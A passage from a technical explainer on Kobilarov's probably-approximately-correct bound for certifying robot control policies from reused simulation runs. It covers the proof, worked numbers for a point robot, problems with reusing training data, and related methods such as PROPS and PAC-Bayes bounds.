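Since αNĴ_α is the sum of the terms ψ(αX_k), the exponential splits into one factor per run. For independent runs, the average of the product is the product of the averages, so the right-hand side equals

e^(−s + αNJ̄) · Π E[ exp(−ψ(αX_k)) ].

The next step uses a property of ψ:

exp(−ψ(x)) = 1/(1 + x + x²/2) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2.

To check it, multiply the two polynomials. The product is 1 + x⁴/4, which is never less than 1. Taking averages, and using the fact that 1 + y ≤ e^y for every y, one gets

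E[ exp(−ψ(αX_k)) ] ≤ 1 − αJ̄ + (α²/2) E[X_k²] ≤ exp( −αJ̄ + (α²/2) E[X_k²] ).

There are N such factors, and together their −αJ̄ terms cancel the +αNJ̄ in front. Only the second moments E[X_k²] remain:

Pr[ αN(J̄ − Ĵ_α) ≥ s ] ≤ exp( −s + (α²/2) Σ E[X_k²] ).

Choosing s so that the right-hand side equals δ, and dividing by αN, shows that with confidence 1 − δ

J̄ ≤ Ĵ_α + (α/(2N)) Σ E[X_k²] + ln(1/δ)/(αN).

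The team cannot compute E[X_k²], because it depends on the unknown costs. But if the cost of a run from π_i never exceeds b_i, then the second moment of the weighted cost is at most b_i² times the second moment of the weight. That second moment is exp(D₂(π‖π_i)), where D₂ is the *Rényi divergence* of order 2, a measure of how far two distributions differ:

D₂(π‖π_i) = ln ∫ π(ξ)² / π_i(ξ) dξ.

Substituting this gives Kobilarov's Proposition 1. With confidence 1 − δ,

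J̄ ≤ Ĵ_α + (α/(2L)) Σ b_i² exp(D₂(π‖π_i)) + ln(1/δ)/(αLM),

where the sum runs over the L earlier distributions. This is a *PAC bound*, short for "probably approximately correct", because it holds with a stated confidence after a finite number of runs. Kobilarov takes the smallest value of the right-hand side over all α > 0. The proof above treats both α and the new policy distribution as fixed before the runs, and whether they may depend on the data is a separate problem.

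*Probably Approximately Correct Nonlinear Model Predictive Control (PAC-NMPC)* (Polevoy, Kobilarov and Moore, 2022) builds a vehicle controller around this bound and presents it as a sum of three terms. The first is the reweighted cost of the old runs. The second penalizes moving away from the earlier distributions, and more runs do not reduce it if α is fixed. The third accounts for the finite number of runs and shrinks as LM grows. A larger α raises the second term and lowers the third.

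When costs cannot be negative, this proof does not need Catoni's function ψ. For such costs, e^(−x) is also at most 1 − x + x²/2, so every step would also work with the ordinary weighted average. Since ψ(x) is never larger than x here, Kobilarov's version gives a bound no higher than the ordinary average would, and one failed run with a very large weight cannot raise it much. The divergence term provides the protection against underestimating the risk.

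Another common remedy for extreme weights is to divide the weighted sum by the sum of the weights. Metelli and colleagues note that this makes the runs interdependent and introduces a bias. The proof of Proposition 1 requires one independent factor per run, so it does not cover these normalised weights. Polevoy and colleagues use them when they minimise the bound, so the proposition does not directly guarantee the values they obtain.

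### How far the policy can move

Cortes and colleagues show that the variance of the weights is exp(D₂) − 1. It follows that exp(D₂) is at least 1 and equals 1 only if the distribution has not changed. For a new Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, and an old one with mean μ_i and covariance Σ_i, Kobilarov's general formula becomes

D₂ = (μ − μ_i)ᵀ (2Σ_i − Σ)⁻¹ (μ − μ_i) − ½ ln( |2Σ_i − Σ| · |Σ| / |Σ_i|² ),

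where the vertical bars denote determinants. If the covariances are equal, the logarithm is zero and D₂ is the squared distance between the means, measured in standard deviations. Moving one gain by one standard deviation gives D₂ = 1. Moving three independent gains by one standard deviation each gives D₂ = 3, and the second moment of the weights rises from 2.7 to 20.

The formula holds only when 2Σ_i − Σ is positive definite, which for one gain means that the new variance is less than twice the old one. At or above that limit, D₂ is infinite and the bound is useless however many runs there are. With several gains, D₂ is infinite if the variance of even one of them has doubled.

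An experiment by Cortes and colleagues illustrates the threshold, which is a ratio of old to new standard deviation of about 0.71. They trained a simple classifier on reweighted data drawn from Gaussian mixtures. Training succeeded at a ratio of 0.75, but at 0.3 the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training points. When the old distribution is narrow and the new one is wide, a few extreme samples receive such large weights that they outweigh all the others.

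Narrowing the distribution is safer, but it still increases D₂. Halving the standard deviations of three gains without moving their means gives D₂ = 1.24, and D₂ grows without limit as the distribution narrows further. Training usually narrows the distribution around the best gains, so runs from early rounds gradually become less useful as evidence.

Adding runs from a distant earlier distribution can make the bound worse. Suppose the team has 200 runs from a distribution one standard deviation away and 200 from a second distribution two standard deviations away in the same gain. With only the nearer 200 runs, the bound on a failure probability can go as low as 29% at 95% confidence. With all 400, it cannot go below 66%, because the penalty averages exp(1) = 2.7 with exp(4) = 55. Kobilarov limits this effect by using only runs from recent rounds, at most ten rounds for the point robot and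 five for the quadrotor.

*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) uses a later approach that avoids most of this problem by dividing the new density by the average of all the earlier densities. A run then gets a large weight only if its gains were unlikely under the combined earlier distributions. The method also caps the weights at a level that depends on the number of runs and on a Rényi divergence between the new distribution and the combined earlier ones.

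### The smallest value the bound can return

For a failure probability, every cost limit b_i is 1. Let V be the average of exp(D₂) over the earlier distributions. The second and third terms of the bound are then αV/2 and ln(1/δ)/(αLM). Their sum is smallest at

α = √( 2 ln(1/δ) / (V·LM) ),

where it equals √(2V ln(1/δ)/(LM)). The first term cannot be negative, and V is at least 1. The bound can therefore never be lower than

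√( 2 ln(1/δ) / (LM) ).

The bound reaches its minimum only if no run fails and the policy distribution has not changed. Kobilarov does not discuss this minimum, but it follows from his formula. At 95% confidence, it is 7.7% for 1,000 runs, the number he uses for each quadrotor bound, and 5.5% for 2,000 runs.

Kobilarov's bound needs about 60,000 runs without a failure to certify a failure probability of at most 1% at 95% confidence. The exact binomial bound on a fixed policy needs 299, and even Hoeffding's inequality needs only a quarter as many runs as Kobilarov's bound. The number of runs Kobilarov's bound needs rises quickly when the policy distribution changes. The table assumes 95% confidence, no failures, and the same distance from every earlier distribution to the new one.

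| Change in the policy distribution | D₂ | Lowest bound with 2,000 runs | Runs needed to certify 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.5% | 60,000 |
| One gain moves by 1 standard deviation | 1 | 9.0% | 163,000 |
| Three gains halve their standard deviation | 1.24 | 10.2% | 207,000 |
| Three gains move by 1 standard deviation | 3 | 24.5% | 1.2 million |
| One gain moves by 2 standard deviations | 4 | 40.4% | 3.3 million |
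| One gain doubles its variance | infinite | none | no number suffices |

The cause is the last step of the proof, which replaces the actual second moment of the weighted cost with its worst-case value. For a failure probability, the cost is 0 or 1, so its square equals the cost. If the distribution has not changed, all weights are 1 and the second moment is the failure probability q. For a policy that fails in 1% of its runs, the second moment is then 0.01, but the bound uses 1.

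Keeping q in the formula can make the bound much tighter. With α = 1 and no failures, the inequality before the last step of the proof becomes q ≤ q/2 + ln(1/δ)/N, so q ≤ 2 ln(1/δ)/N. Certifying q ≤ 1% then takes 600 runs instead of 60,000. This bound follows from the proof when the policy distribution is unchanged, but Kobilarov does not state it.

Cortes and colleagues provide a way to keep some of this advantage when the distribution does change. They prove that the second moment of the weighted cost is at most

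exp(D_(a+1)) · q^(1 − 1/a)

for any a ≥ 1, where D_(a+1) is the Rényi divergence of order a + 1. With a = 1, the factor q disappears and the result is the limit that Kobilarov uses. With a larger a, the limit shrinks as failures become rarer, in exchange for a larger divergence. For one gain that moves by one standard deviation and a failure rate of 1%, a = 3 gives 0.34 instead of 2.7. Putting this into the same proof would reduce the runs needed to certify 1% from 163,000 to about 20,500.

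Some of the increase in the bound is unavoidable. Suppose the robot collides exactly when its gain is more than 2.75 standard deviations above the old mean. Collisions then occur in 0.3% of runs under the old distribution, and in 4% if training raises the mean by one standard deviation. The chance that 1,000 old runs contain no collision is just over 5%. A method that always returned a bound below 4% after 1,000 runs without a failure would therefore be wrong too often for 95% confidence. If the distribution had not changed, the exact bound for the same record would be 0.3%.

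Metelli and colleagues prove more generally that, for any estimator, there are cases in which the error is at least of the order √(exp(D₂) ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least δ. Kobilarov's margin has the same form, so in the worst case only its constant could improve. The worst case is an old policy that almost never uses the gains with which the new one fails. The large savings above are possible because they rely on failures being rare. In the example with the collision threshold, Kobilarov's lowest possible bound for 1,000 runs is 12.8%, so roughly a third of it is an unavoidable result of using old runs.

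The reviewers of the 2015 paper also questioned the bound's tightness. One asked whether the robust estimate is small enough, for any choice of α, to make the bound meaningful. Kobilarov replied that the simulations suggest the bound "can be tight" if the robust estimate is small, and that he expected it to be small because of its smoothing effect. Another reviewer suspected that his closed-form value of α was not the best choice. Kobilarov answered that it is typically close to the optimal value.

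The answer about α is plausible, because at these values of α the function ψ hardly changes ordinary costs, so α mainly affects the other two terms. But the answer about tightness addresses the wrong part of the formula, because even if the robust estimate is zero and α is ideal, the other two terms keep the bound above 5% for 2,000 runs. A margin of five to eight percentage points is tight enough for a policy that still collides in 15% of its runs, but too wide to guarantee a 1% target.

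### Weighting actions instead of gains

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a machine learns from rewards by trial and error, call this problem off-policy evaluation. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, published a bound in the same year as Kobilarov. Their policies do not draw gains once per run. Instead, they draw an action at every time step, with probabilities that depend on the current state. The weight of a trajectory with states s_t and actions a_t is then a product over all its T steps:

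w(τ) = Π π(a_t|s_t) / π_i(a_t|s_t).

The robot's unknown mechanics cancel out here too, but the range of the weight grows exponentially with the length of the run. If the new policy at most doubles the probability of any action, the largest possible weight is about a million after 20 steps and about 10³⁰ after 100. Kobilarov's method uses a single ratio as the weight, regardless of the run's length.

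The divergence is also harder to compute for whole trajectories than for Gaussian distributions over gains, where Kobilarov has an exact formula and needs no estimate. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) explains that the computation requires an integral over all possible trajectories and, if the environment is random, a model of the environment. The paper derives an upper bound for tasks of fixed length, but calls it "typically ultraconservative" and proposes estimating the divergence from samples.

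Kobilarov's method works less well when the policy has many parameters, because the second moment of its weights can become very large. If a neural network has 1,000 independent parameters and each moves by only a tenth of a standard deviation, D₂ is 10 and the second moment is about 22,000. Weights over actions do not depend directly on the number of parameters, so they suit a large network with short runs. Kobilarov's method suits a controller with a few gains and long runs.

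Thomas and colleagues deal with extreme weights by capping them. They want a lower bound on the expected reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and reducing large values can only lower the average of the weighted rewards, so the cap cannot make the bound too optimistic. If Y_k is the smaller of the weighted reward and a cap c, their bound for a single common cap is

(average of Y) − √( 2 v̂ ln(2/δ)/n ) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

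where v̂ is the sample variance of the Y_k. A low cap discards too much reward, and a high one inflates the last term. They choose c with a twentieth of the data and compute the bound from the rest, because the theorem requires a cap that does not depend on the runs in the bound.

They tested the bound on 100,000 trajectories of up to 20 steps from a simplified version of the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The weighted rewards averaged 0.191. The largest observed was about 316, although the largest possible was around 2.5 billion. At 95% confidence, their method gave a lower bound of 0.154. Hoeffding's inequality gave −5,831,000, and an existing inequality that uses the sample variance but no cap gave −129,703, although the quantity being bounded cannot be negative.

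The same inequality can bound a failure probability if each successful run gets a reward of 1 and the weights are over gains. The failure probability is then at most 1 minus the lower bound on success. If the policy distribution has not changed and the cap is 1, about 860 runs without a failure certify a failure rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence. The sample variance is zero in this case, so no worst-case second moment adds to the number of runs required. But once the mean of one gain moves by a standard deviation, the weights of the successful runs vary even if nothing fails, and the requirement rises to well over 100,000 runs. These figures are calculated from the formula, not taken from the paper.

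Such guarantees can require a lot of data in practice. In their second test, Thomas and colleagues trained a simulator on real data from a large company's website and used it to evaluate a new policy for choosing advertisements. The old policy received about 0.0765 clicks per visitor over 20 steps and the new one about 0.086. They needed 2 million simulated trajectories of the old policy to show with 95% confidence that the new one was better. The website has hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so collecting that much data would take days or weeks. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, the same researchers then presented an algorithm that proposes new policies itself. The user sets a minimum performance, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum is at most δ.

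*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) concludes that the 2015 method needs too much data to give tight bounds in fields such as robotics, where data are scarce. At five minutes per run, 2 million runs of a physical robot would take 19 years. Kobilarov's bound needs fewer runs when the policy has only a few gains and changes slowly, but a 1% certificate still requires tens of thousands of runs, which is realistic only in a simulator.

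## Worked example: a point robot steering around obstacles

Kobilarov first computes his bound for the point robot with three gains. The example is small enough to write out in full and shows how low the bound can go under good conditions.

### The robot and its controller

At time step k the robot has position p_k and velocity v_k. The controller commands an acceleration u_k, and a random disturbance w_k adds to it. Over a step of length Δt, the motion is

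p_(k+1) = p_k + Δt·v_k + ½Δt²·(u_k + w_k)

v_(k+1) = v_k + Δt·(u_k + w_k).

Engineers call this system a double integrator because acceleration is integrated once to get velocity and again to get position. With steps of 0.1 seconds, an acceleration of 1 m/s² changes the velocity by 0.1 m/s in one step but the position by only 5 millimetres. The robot therefore has to start turning well before it reaches a pillar.

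The controller computes its command as

u = k_p(p_f − p) + k_d(v_f − v) + k_o·φ,

where p_f and v_f are the position and velocity wanted at the goal. The gain k_p sets the pull towards the goal, k_d damps the motion, and k_o scales an avoidance force φ that depends on the robot's state and the pillars. Kobilarov offers two choices for φ. One pushes the robot away from pillars, as if each stood on a hill. The other acts at right angles to the velocity, so it turns the robot without slowing it down and has no effect on a robot at rest.

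In his reply to the paper's reviewers, Kobilarov says he always sets the mean of the initial gains to 1, without hand-tuning. These values are mediocre, because a robot with k_p = k_d = 1 that starts from rest on an empty floor, with no disturbances and no limit on acceleration, overshoots its goal by 16% of the starting distance. Raising k_d to 2 removes the overshoot.

The start, the goal and the disturbances are drawn from Gaussian distributions, while the pillars are fixed. The start can occasionally lie inside a pillar, and no choice of gains prevents that collision.

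### One round of training

A round begins with 200 runs. Before each one, the software draws three gains from the current policy distribution, along with a start, a goal and disturbances. It then simulates the run and records the cost J and whether the robot hit a pillar.

The next step is *reward-weighted regression*, which fits a new Gaussian to the 200 sets of gains and gives more weight to those whose runs cost less. Run j receives the share

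s_j = exp(−βJ_j) / Σ exp(−βJ_l),

where the sum covers all 200 runs and β is a positive number. The new mean and covariance are

μ = Σ s_j ξ_j,  Σ_new = Σ s_j (ξ_j − μ)(ξ_j − μ)ᵀ.

These shares serve only to train the policy. They are separate from the importance weights in the bound.

The table works through an invented round with four runs, one gain and β = 1.

| Damping gain | Cost J | exp(−J) | Share |
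|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 2 | 0.135 | 66% |
| 1.2 | 3 | 0.050 | 24% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.018 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.002 | 1% |

The mean gain rises from 1.00 to 1.43, and the standard deviation falls from 0.47 to 0.27. The Rényi divergence D₂ between the new and old Gaussians is 0.79. With β = 0.25, the mean would rise only to 1.16, and D₂ would be 0.11. A large β speeds up training but makes the old runs weaker evidence about the new policy. Kobilarov adjusts β as training proceeds.

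The method needs no derivatives of the cost, so it also works with a cost that jumps when the robot hits something. But it runs each set of gains only once, so a low cost due to luck gets as much weight as one due to a good policy, which matters for safety. Suppose cautious gains always give a cost of 3, while bold gains give 1 or 6 with equal probability, for an average of 3.5. With β = 1, the bold gains get on average 3.7 times as much weight as the cautious ones, even if the cost of 6 represents a crash.

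The cost must also penalise collisions or closeness to pillars. A simulated point can pass straight through a pillar, so without this penalty, training may favour gains that take a shorter path through the pillars. Kobilarov's general cost can include such a penalty. Sheckells, Garimella and colleagues define one for a small off-road car in *Using Data-Driven Domain Randomization to Transfer Robust Control Policies to Mobile Robots*. Their penalty is zero beyond an outer distance from the nearest obstacle, small between the outer distance and an inner one, and large within the inner distance. It also grows with the car's speed.

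The training is not guaranteed to find the best gains. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves that the method reaches the best policy when no function approximation is used, meaning that the policy can take any form. Kobilarov's robot has a controller of fixed form, a single Gaussian over its gains and 200 noisy runs per round, so the theorem does not apply. His bound holds for any update rule, so it does not require the training to succeed. Sheckells and colleagues list reward-weighted regression as one possible update but use another that minimises the bound. Sefati, Mishra and colleagues, in *Robust Policy Search for an Agile Ground Vehicle Under Perception Uncertainty*, consider updates that minimise the bound particularly useful because training then also produces a performance guarantee.

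At the end of the round, the software computes the bound, before the new policy has made any runs. It uses the runs from the latest ten policy distributions, or from all of them if there have been fewer than ten. Ten distributions provide 2,000 runs.

Suppose the importance weights of the colliding runs in this window add up to 60. The estimated collision probability of the new policy is then 60/2,000, or 3%. Suppose also the standard deviations of all three gains shrank by 5% per round while the gains' means stayed the same. The average of exp(D₂) over the window is then 1.46. At 95% confidence, the divergence term and the sample-size term each add 3.3 percentage points to the estimate, so the bound is 9.6%.

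### What the plots show

Kobilarov shows sampled trajectories from rounds 1, 4, 9 and 28, by which point the robot had made 5,600 runs. About 30% of runs under the initial policy end in a collision, and the bound on the probability of collision eventually drops below 10%.

He plots expected cost and collision probability against the training round. Each plot has three curves: the ordinary estimate, the robust estimate that uses Catoni's function ψ, and the bound. One reviewer complained that the paper said very little about these plots and that they were hard to interpret. Much of what they show follows from the formula for the bound.

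The collision bound would fall during the first ten rounds even if the policy had been perfect from the start, because the window is still filling up. Kobilarov states a confidence level, 95%, only for his quadrotor. If we use that level here, the collision bound cannot be lower than 17.3% after one round, when there are 200 runs. The minimum falls to 12.2% after two rounds, 7.7% after five and 5.5% after ten, and then stays constant.

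The policy also improved. If the final bound is below 10% and at least 5.5 points of it are margin, the estimated collision probability must be below 4.5%. Some of the improvement from 30% may come from the narrower distribution rather than from better average gains. For example, if the initial standard deviation were 0.5, 2.3% of draws would have a negative damping gain, which speeds the robot up instead of slowing it down. Such draws disappear as the distribution narrows, even if its mean never moves.

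The ordinary and robust estimates are nearly identical, as one should expect with a window of 2,000 runs, although Kobilarov calls this surprising. With that many runs, the best value of α is about 0.055 or less. At 0.055, a collision with an importance weight of 10 still counts as 9.66 in the robust estimate. The two curves would separate visibly only if collisions with much larger weights made up a substantial part of the total. Catoni's function therefore hardly affected the result, and nearly all of the gap between the estimate and the bound comes from the other two terms.

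The plot of expected cost is harder to interpret because the margin is proportional to the cost limit b, and Kobilarov gives no value for b. At 95% confidence, the margin is at least 5.5% of b. If b were 20, the margin would be at least 1.1, on a plot whose vertical axis runs from 0 to 8. His typical cost also grows with the squared distance from the goal, so it has no upper limit and one would have to cap it.

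*RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues, 2026) restates the bound and requires only that b exceed the costs of the sampled runs. The proof needs a stronger condition, because if b is the largest cost in 200 runs, the next run from the same distribution has about one chance in 200 of exceeding it. The collision bound does not have this problem.

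### Why more rounds cannot certify 1%

Even with a full window of 2,000 runs, the lowest possible collision bound at 95% confidence is 5.5%, and this requires that no run in the window collides and that the policy distribution has stopped changing. The minimum rises to 9.0% if D₂ is 1 against every earlier distribution and to 24.5% if D₂ is 3.

During training, D₂ is small for the latest distribution and larger for older ones. If the standard deviations of all three gains shrink by 5% per round, the minimum bound is 6.6%. If they shrink by 10% per round, it is 10.4%, and dropping the three oldest distributions from the window would lower it to 9.5%. Kobilarov's final bound is below 10%, so at 95% confidence the standard deviations of his gains could not still have been shrinking by 10% per round.

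Kobilarov writes that more samples and more iterations could reduce the collision bound further. More samples per round would reduce it, but more iterations help only until the policy stops changing and stops colliding. After that, each new round of 200 runs replaces an old one in the ten-round window, so the bound stays at 5.5%. Reaching 1% with the same window would take about 6,000 runs per round.

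A team that wants to certify that the collision probability is at most 1% should freeze the policy and make 299 new runs, about a twentieth of the number already used for training. That is enough if none of the new runs ends in a collision.

In return, Kobilarov's bound can be computed before the new policy has run at all. This is valuable when a collision would destroy a real vehicle, but it matters little for a simulated point robot, because another 299 runs take almost no effort.

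### The certificate in words

At the end of the training, a user might state the result as follows:

> With 95% confidence, the probability that a future run of the final policy contains a collision is at most 10%.

The statement depends on all of these conditions:

- A future run has the same number of time steps, of the same length, as the training runs.
- A collision means that the robot's position is inside a pillar at one or more time steps. Contact between time steps does not count.
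- The start, goal and disturbances come from the same Gaussian distributions as in training, and the pillars have not moved.
- The robot moves exactly as the two equations prescribe, and the controller knows its position and velocity without error.
- The robot draws new gains from the final Gaussian before every run.
- The evidence consists of 2,000 independent runs, 200 from each of the ten policy distributions before the final one.
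- The team decided before training how many rounds there would be.
- The final policy distribution was chosen without using the 2,000 runs.

Users are likely to break the condition about drawing gains, because it seems natural to keep the average gains after training. Polevoy and colleagues execute the average plan in their vehicle controller, but they add a final optimisation step that reduces the variances to a small preset value, which brings the bound closer to what the vehicle does. A simpler solution for the point robot is to fix the gains at their average and make the 299 fresh runs with those.

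The condition about the number of rounds conflicts with Kobilarov's procedure, which stops as soon as the bound falls below a threshold. A team can keep the option of stopping after any of 28 rounds by dividing the 5% error probability equally among them, but this raises the smallest possible bound from 5.5% to 8.0%.

The experiment also violates the last condition. Reward-weighted regression computed the final mean and covariance from the newest 200 runs in the window, and the older runs had shaped the earlier distributions. The proof therefore does not yet justify the 95% confidence level. A certificate computed from fresh runs avoids this problem.

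## Keeping the bound valid when the same runs choose the policy

The proof of Proposition 1, Kobilarov's bound, assumes that the policy distribution π and the number α are fixed before the runs are sampled. In training, the update chooses π based on the runs, so the proof does not cover the point robot's final policy.

### What goes wrong in the proof

The proof requires every weighted cost to have the same average, J̄, and the runs to be independent so that their averages can be multiplied. Both conditions hold if π is fixed before the runs. If training picks π from the runs, it favours gains that happened to do well in them. Failed runs then get small importance weights partly because they failed, so the estimate tends to be too low. The weight of one run also depends on how the other runs turned out, so the factors in the proof are no longer independent.

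Suppose, as an invented example, that random gusts cause all collisions, so every policy collides in 30% of its runs. A team makes 2,000 runs with one policy distribution, then shifts the mean of the gains by half a standard deviation in whichever direction most lowers the estimated collision rate. With three gains, the estimate falls to about 29%, and the other terms of the bound add at least 6.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the bound still holds. With 1,000 parameters, the team has so many directions to choose from that the estimate falls to about 16% and the bound to about 22%, which is below the true rate of 30%. Almost any batch of 2,000 runs with that many parameters would give a bound that is too low.

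For a controller with a few gains, the bound's margin is therefore probably wide enough to cover the error. But no theorem guarantees this, so a team cannot claim 95% confidence for the result.

Early runs can influence which gains the robot tries in later rounds without invalidating the bound, as long as π and α are fixed in advance. Given the history so far, the next run's factor still has the average that the proof needs, and a standard martingale argument completes the proof. (A martingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given its past, equals its current value.) *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) makes a related point about a different estimation method, whose error analysis has a martingale structure for a fixed policy but loses it when the policy depends on the samples.

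This account of the gap follows from the proof, though Kobilarov does not discuss it directly. His conclusion describes the results as "bounds for fixed policies" and suggests extending them with a PAC-Bayes approach. Earlier in the paper, however, he writes that one can stop training at any time and predict the new policy's performance from the previous rounds' runs. One reviewer called the analysis "half-complete" because it did not consider how the bound and the policy update work together. Kobilarov replied that he only wanted to develop a way to certify policies and left the analysis of a complete algorithm to future work.

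### The number α, the cost limit and the stopping rule

Choosing α raises the same problem as choosing π, because Proposition 1 minimizes the bound over α after the runs are known. A team can easily avoid this by using the closed-form α given earlier. That α depends only on the divergences, the number of runs and the confidence level, so it uses no observed costs once π is fixed. Kobilarov found it to be close to the best value, so a team loses little by using it.

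A more serious error is to take the cost limit b from the observed costs. The team has to set b before the first run. Suppose a run normally costs 5, but one run in a thousand ends in a crash that costs 10,000. The expected cost is then about 15. In 200 runs there is an 82% chance of seeing no crash, and the largest observed cost is then 5. With b = 5 and an unchanged policy distribution, Kobilarov's bound is about 5.9 at 95% confidence, which is below the expected cost. The bound would therefore be wrong at least 82% of the time.

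Stopping as soon as the bound falls below a threshold is another problem, because every round is another chance for the bound to be too low by luck. If each bound may be wrong 5% of the time, the permitted error probabilities add up to 100% after 20 rounds. Dividing the 5% equally among 28 rounds, as for the point robot, raises the smallest possible bound from 5.5% to 8.0%. A team that does not want to fix the number of rounds can give round i 1/(i(i + 1)) of the 5%, which makes the smallest possible bound 9.8% in round 28.

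### Training on the bound itself

In 2015 Kobilarov used his bound only to assess policies that another method had trained. Sheckells, Garimella and Kobilarov (2017), in *Robust policy search with applications to safe vehicle navigation*, introduced PAC Robust Policy Search, or PROPS, which trains the policy by minimising the bound. In their later paper on an off-road car, Sheckells and colleagues write the problem as

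minimise Ĵ_α(ν) + α·d(ν, ν₀) + φ(α, N, δ) over ν and α.

Here ν stands for the parameters of the new policy distribution, such as its mean and covariance, and ν₀ for those of the old one. The three terms correspond, in order, to those of Proposition 1.

The advantage of this approach is that the amount of evidence determines how far the policy moves. For a failure probability bounded at 95% confidence from 200 runs, moving one gain by one standard deviation raises the smallest possible bound from 17.3% to 28.5%, so the move is worthwhile only if it lowers the estimated failure rate by more than 11 percentage points. With 2,000 runs, a reduction of 3.6 points is enough. In reward-weighted regression, the engineer instead controls the step size by choosing β. PROPS also avoids that method's bias towards bold gains, because it minimises an estimate of the average cost.

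But minimising the bound worsens the problem of reused runs. Reward-weighted regression doesn't use the bound, whereas PROPS searches for the distribution with the lowest one. Among distributions that are equally good in reality, it will pick the one whose estimate is lowest by luck, as the search does in the gust example. Sheckells and colleagues write that the minimised expression is a bound on the expected cost with probability 1 − δ. Proposition 1 proves this for values of ν and α fixed in advance, but not for the values that the search finds. Their car's controller has eight parameters, and with that many the error in the gust example would be less than two percentage points.

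*Actor-Critic PAC Robust Policy Search* (2019) modifies PROPS to evaluate each step instead of the whole run. The original algorithm gives each run a single score, so one bad turn counts against every good decision in it. The new version evaluates each step by its *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. A learned function, the critic, helps to estimate the advantage. The paper describes the new algorithm as more data-efficient and compares it with the original on a simulated navigation task, using a neural-network model of an off-road vehicle.

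This weakens the guarantee. The bound now applies to the expected advantage, which a team cannot read as a collision probability. Sefati and colleagues point out that the method for estimating advantages trades bias against variance, and more runs do not remove bias. The proof of Proposition 1 also requires independent samples, but successive steps of a run depend on each other.

Sefati and colleagues used the actor-critic version to train two policies for driving a car around a track with pedestrians. The first ignored where the pedestrians were likely to walk and how uncertain their detected positions were, while the second took both into account. The first policy drove through areas where a pedestrian was fairly likely to walk in 60 of 100 simulated test episodes, compared with 20 for the second. The first kept an average distance of 0.71 metres from the region where the nearest pedestrian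 might be and entered that region in five episodes, while the second kept an average distance of 2.01 metres and never entered it.

If the 100 episodes are independent and had no part in training, they give a valid bound without correction. At 95% confidence, the probability of entering the region is at most 10.2% for the simpler policy and 3.0% for the other. Both policies also completed ten episodes on the physical car, which alone would only show that the failure rate is at most 26%. The experiment shows the value of accounting for uncertain pedestrians, but it does not show that minimising a bound makes a robot safer, because both policies were trained by the same method.

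### Keeping some runs out of training

The most direct fix is to train on some runs and compute the bound from others. The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas et al., 2015) searches for a candidate policy with one part of the data and returns it only if it passes a safety test on the rest. Sefati and colleagues place this algorithm in the same family as PROPS, but the held-out test gives it a justification that PROPS lacks.

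The same idea works for Kobilarov's point robot. In each round, the software could use 100 of the 200 runs to update the policy and keep the other 100 for the bound. Only the training runs would then influence the policy distributions, including the final one. The proof therefore applies to the held-out runs, for which the final distribution is effectively fixed in advance. The closed-form α can still be used, because it depends only on the policy distributions and the number of runs.

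Splitting the runs between training and the bound leaves the ten-round window with 1,000 runs for the bound instead of 2,000, which raises the smallest possible bound from 5.5% to 7.7%. If the team also wants to be free to stop after any of 28 rounds, the smallest possible bound rises to 11.2%. Training also becomes noisier because each update uses half as many runs.

The held-out runs no longer give a valid bound if the team uses them to improve the policy. Suppose a candidate fails the safety test, an engineer adjusts the training, and the next candidate passes on the same runs. The first test's results have influenced the new policy, so the team has to divide δ among a fixed number of attempts or collect new runs for each one.

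### Fixing a list of policies in advance

A team that cannot spare any runs can list every policy distribution it might choose, and a few values of α, before the first run. If there are K combinations, it computes each bound with an error probability of δ/K (a union bound), as when choosing among finished policies. It may then pick any combination after seeing the runs.

The bound grows only with the logarithm of K. For 1,000 distributions and ten values of α, K is 10,000, and the smallest possible bound for 2,000 runs rises from 5.5% to 11.0%. Training may still use any method, but its final result must be rounded to a distribution on the list.

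The list soon becomes too long when a policy has many parameters. Ten values for each of three means and three standard deviations make a million distributions, and with ten values of α the smallest possible bound is 13.8%. For a network with 1,000 parameters and ten values for each mean, the smallest possible bound is over 150%, which is useless. A list also applies the same penalty to every policy, whether it is an obvious choice or a far-fetched one.

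### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound removes the need for a list and charges less for likely choices. The team chooses a policy distribution P₀, called the *prior*, before it sees any data. It may then use the data to choose any other distribution P, and the bound is valid for all of them at once. The price depends on how far P is from P₀, measured by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL(P‖P₀) = ∫ P(w) ln( P(w) / P₀(w) ) dw,

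where w stands for the parameters of a policy. The prior does not have to be a good guess. A poor one makes the bound looser, but it is still true.

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, apply such a bound to robots. They use "environment" for everything outside the policy that affects a run, such as the obstacles, the wind or an object that the robot has to grasp. The team has N environments, drawn independently from the operating distribution, and a cost between 0 and 1. Let C_S(P) be the average cost of P in these N environments and C(P) its expected cost in a new one. With confidence 1 − δ,

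C(P) ≤ C_S(P) + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ).

With N = 1,000 environments, a KL divergence of 5 and δ = 0.01, the term ln(2√N/δ) is about 8.75. Adding 5 and dividing by 2,000 gives 0.0069, whose square root is 0.083, so the bound is 8.3 percentage points above the average cost in the training environments. If P had stayed equal to the prior, it would be 6.6 points above. For a policy fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality adds 4.8 points.

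The standard proof shows why the choice of P may depend on the data. Let Ĉ(w) be the average cost of a single policy w in the N environments, and C(w) its expected cost. Define

kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ),

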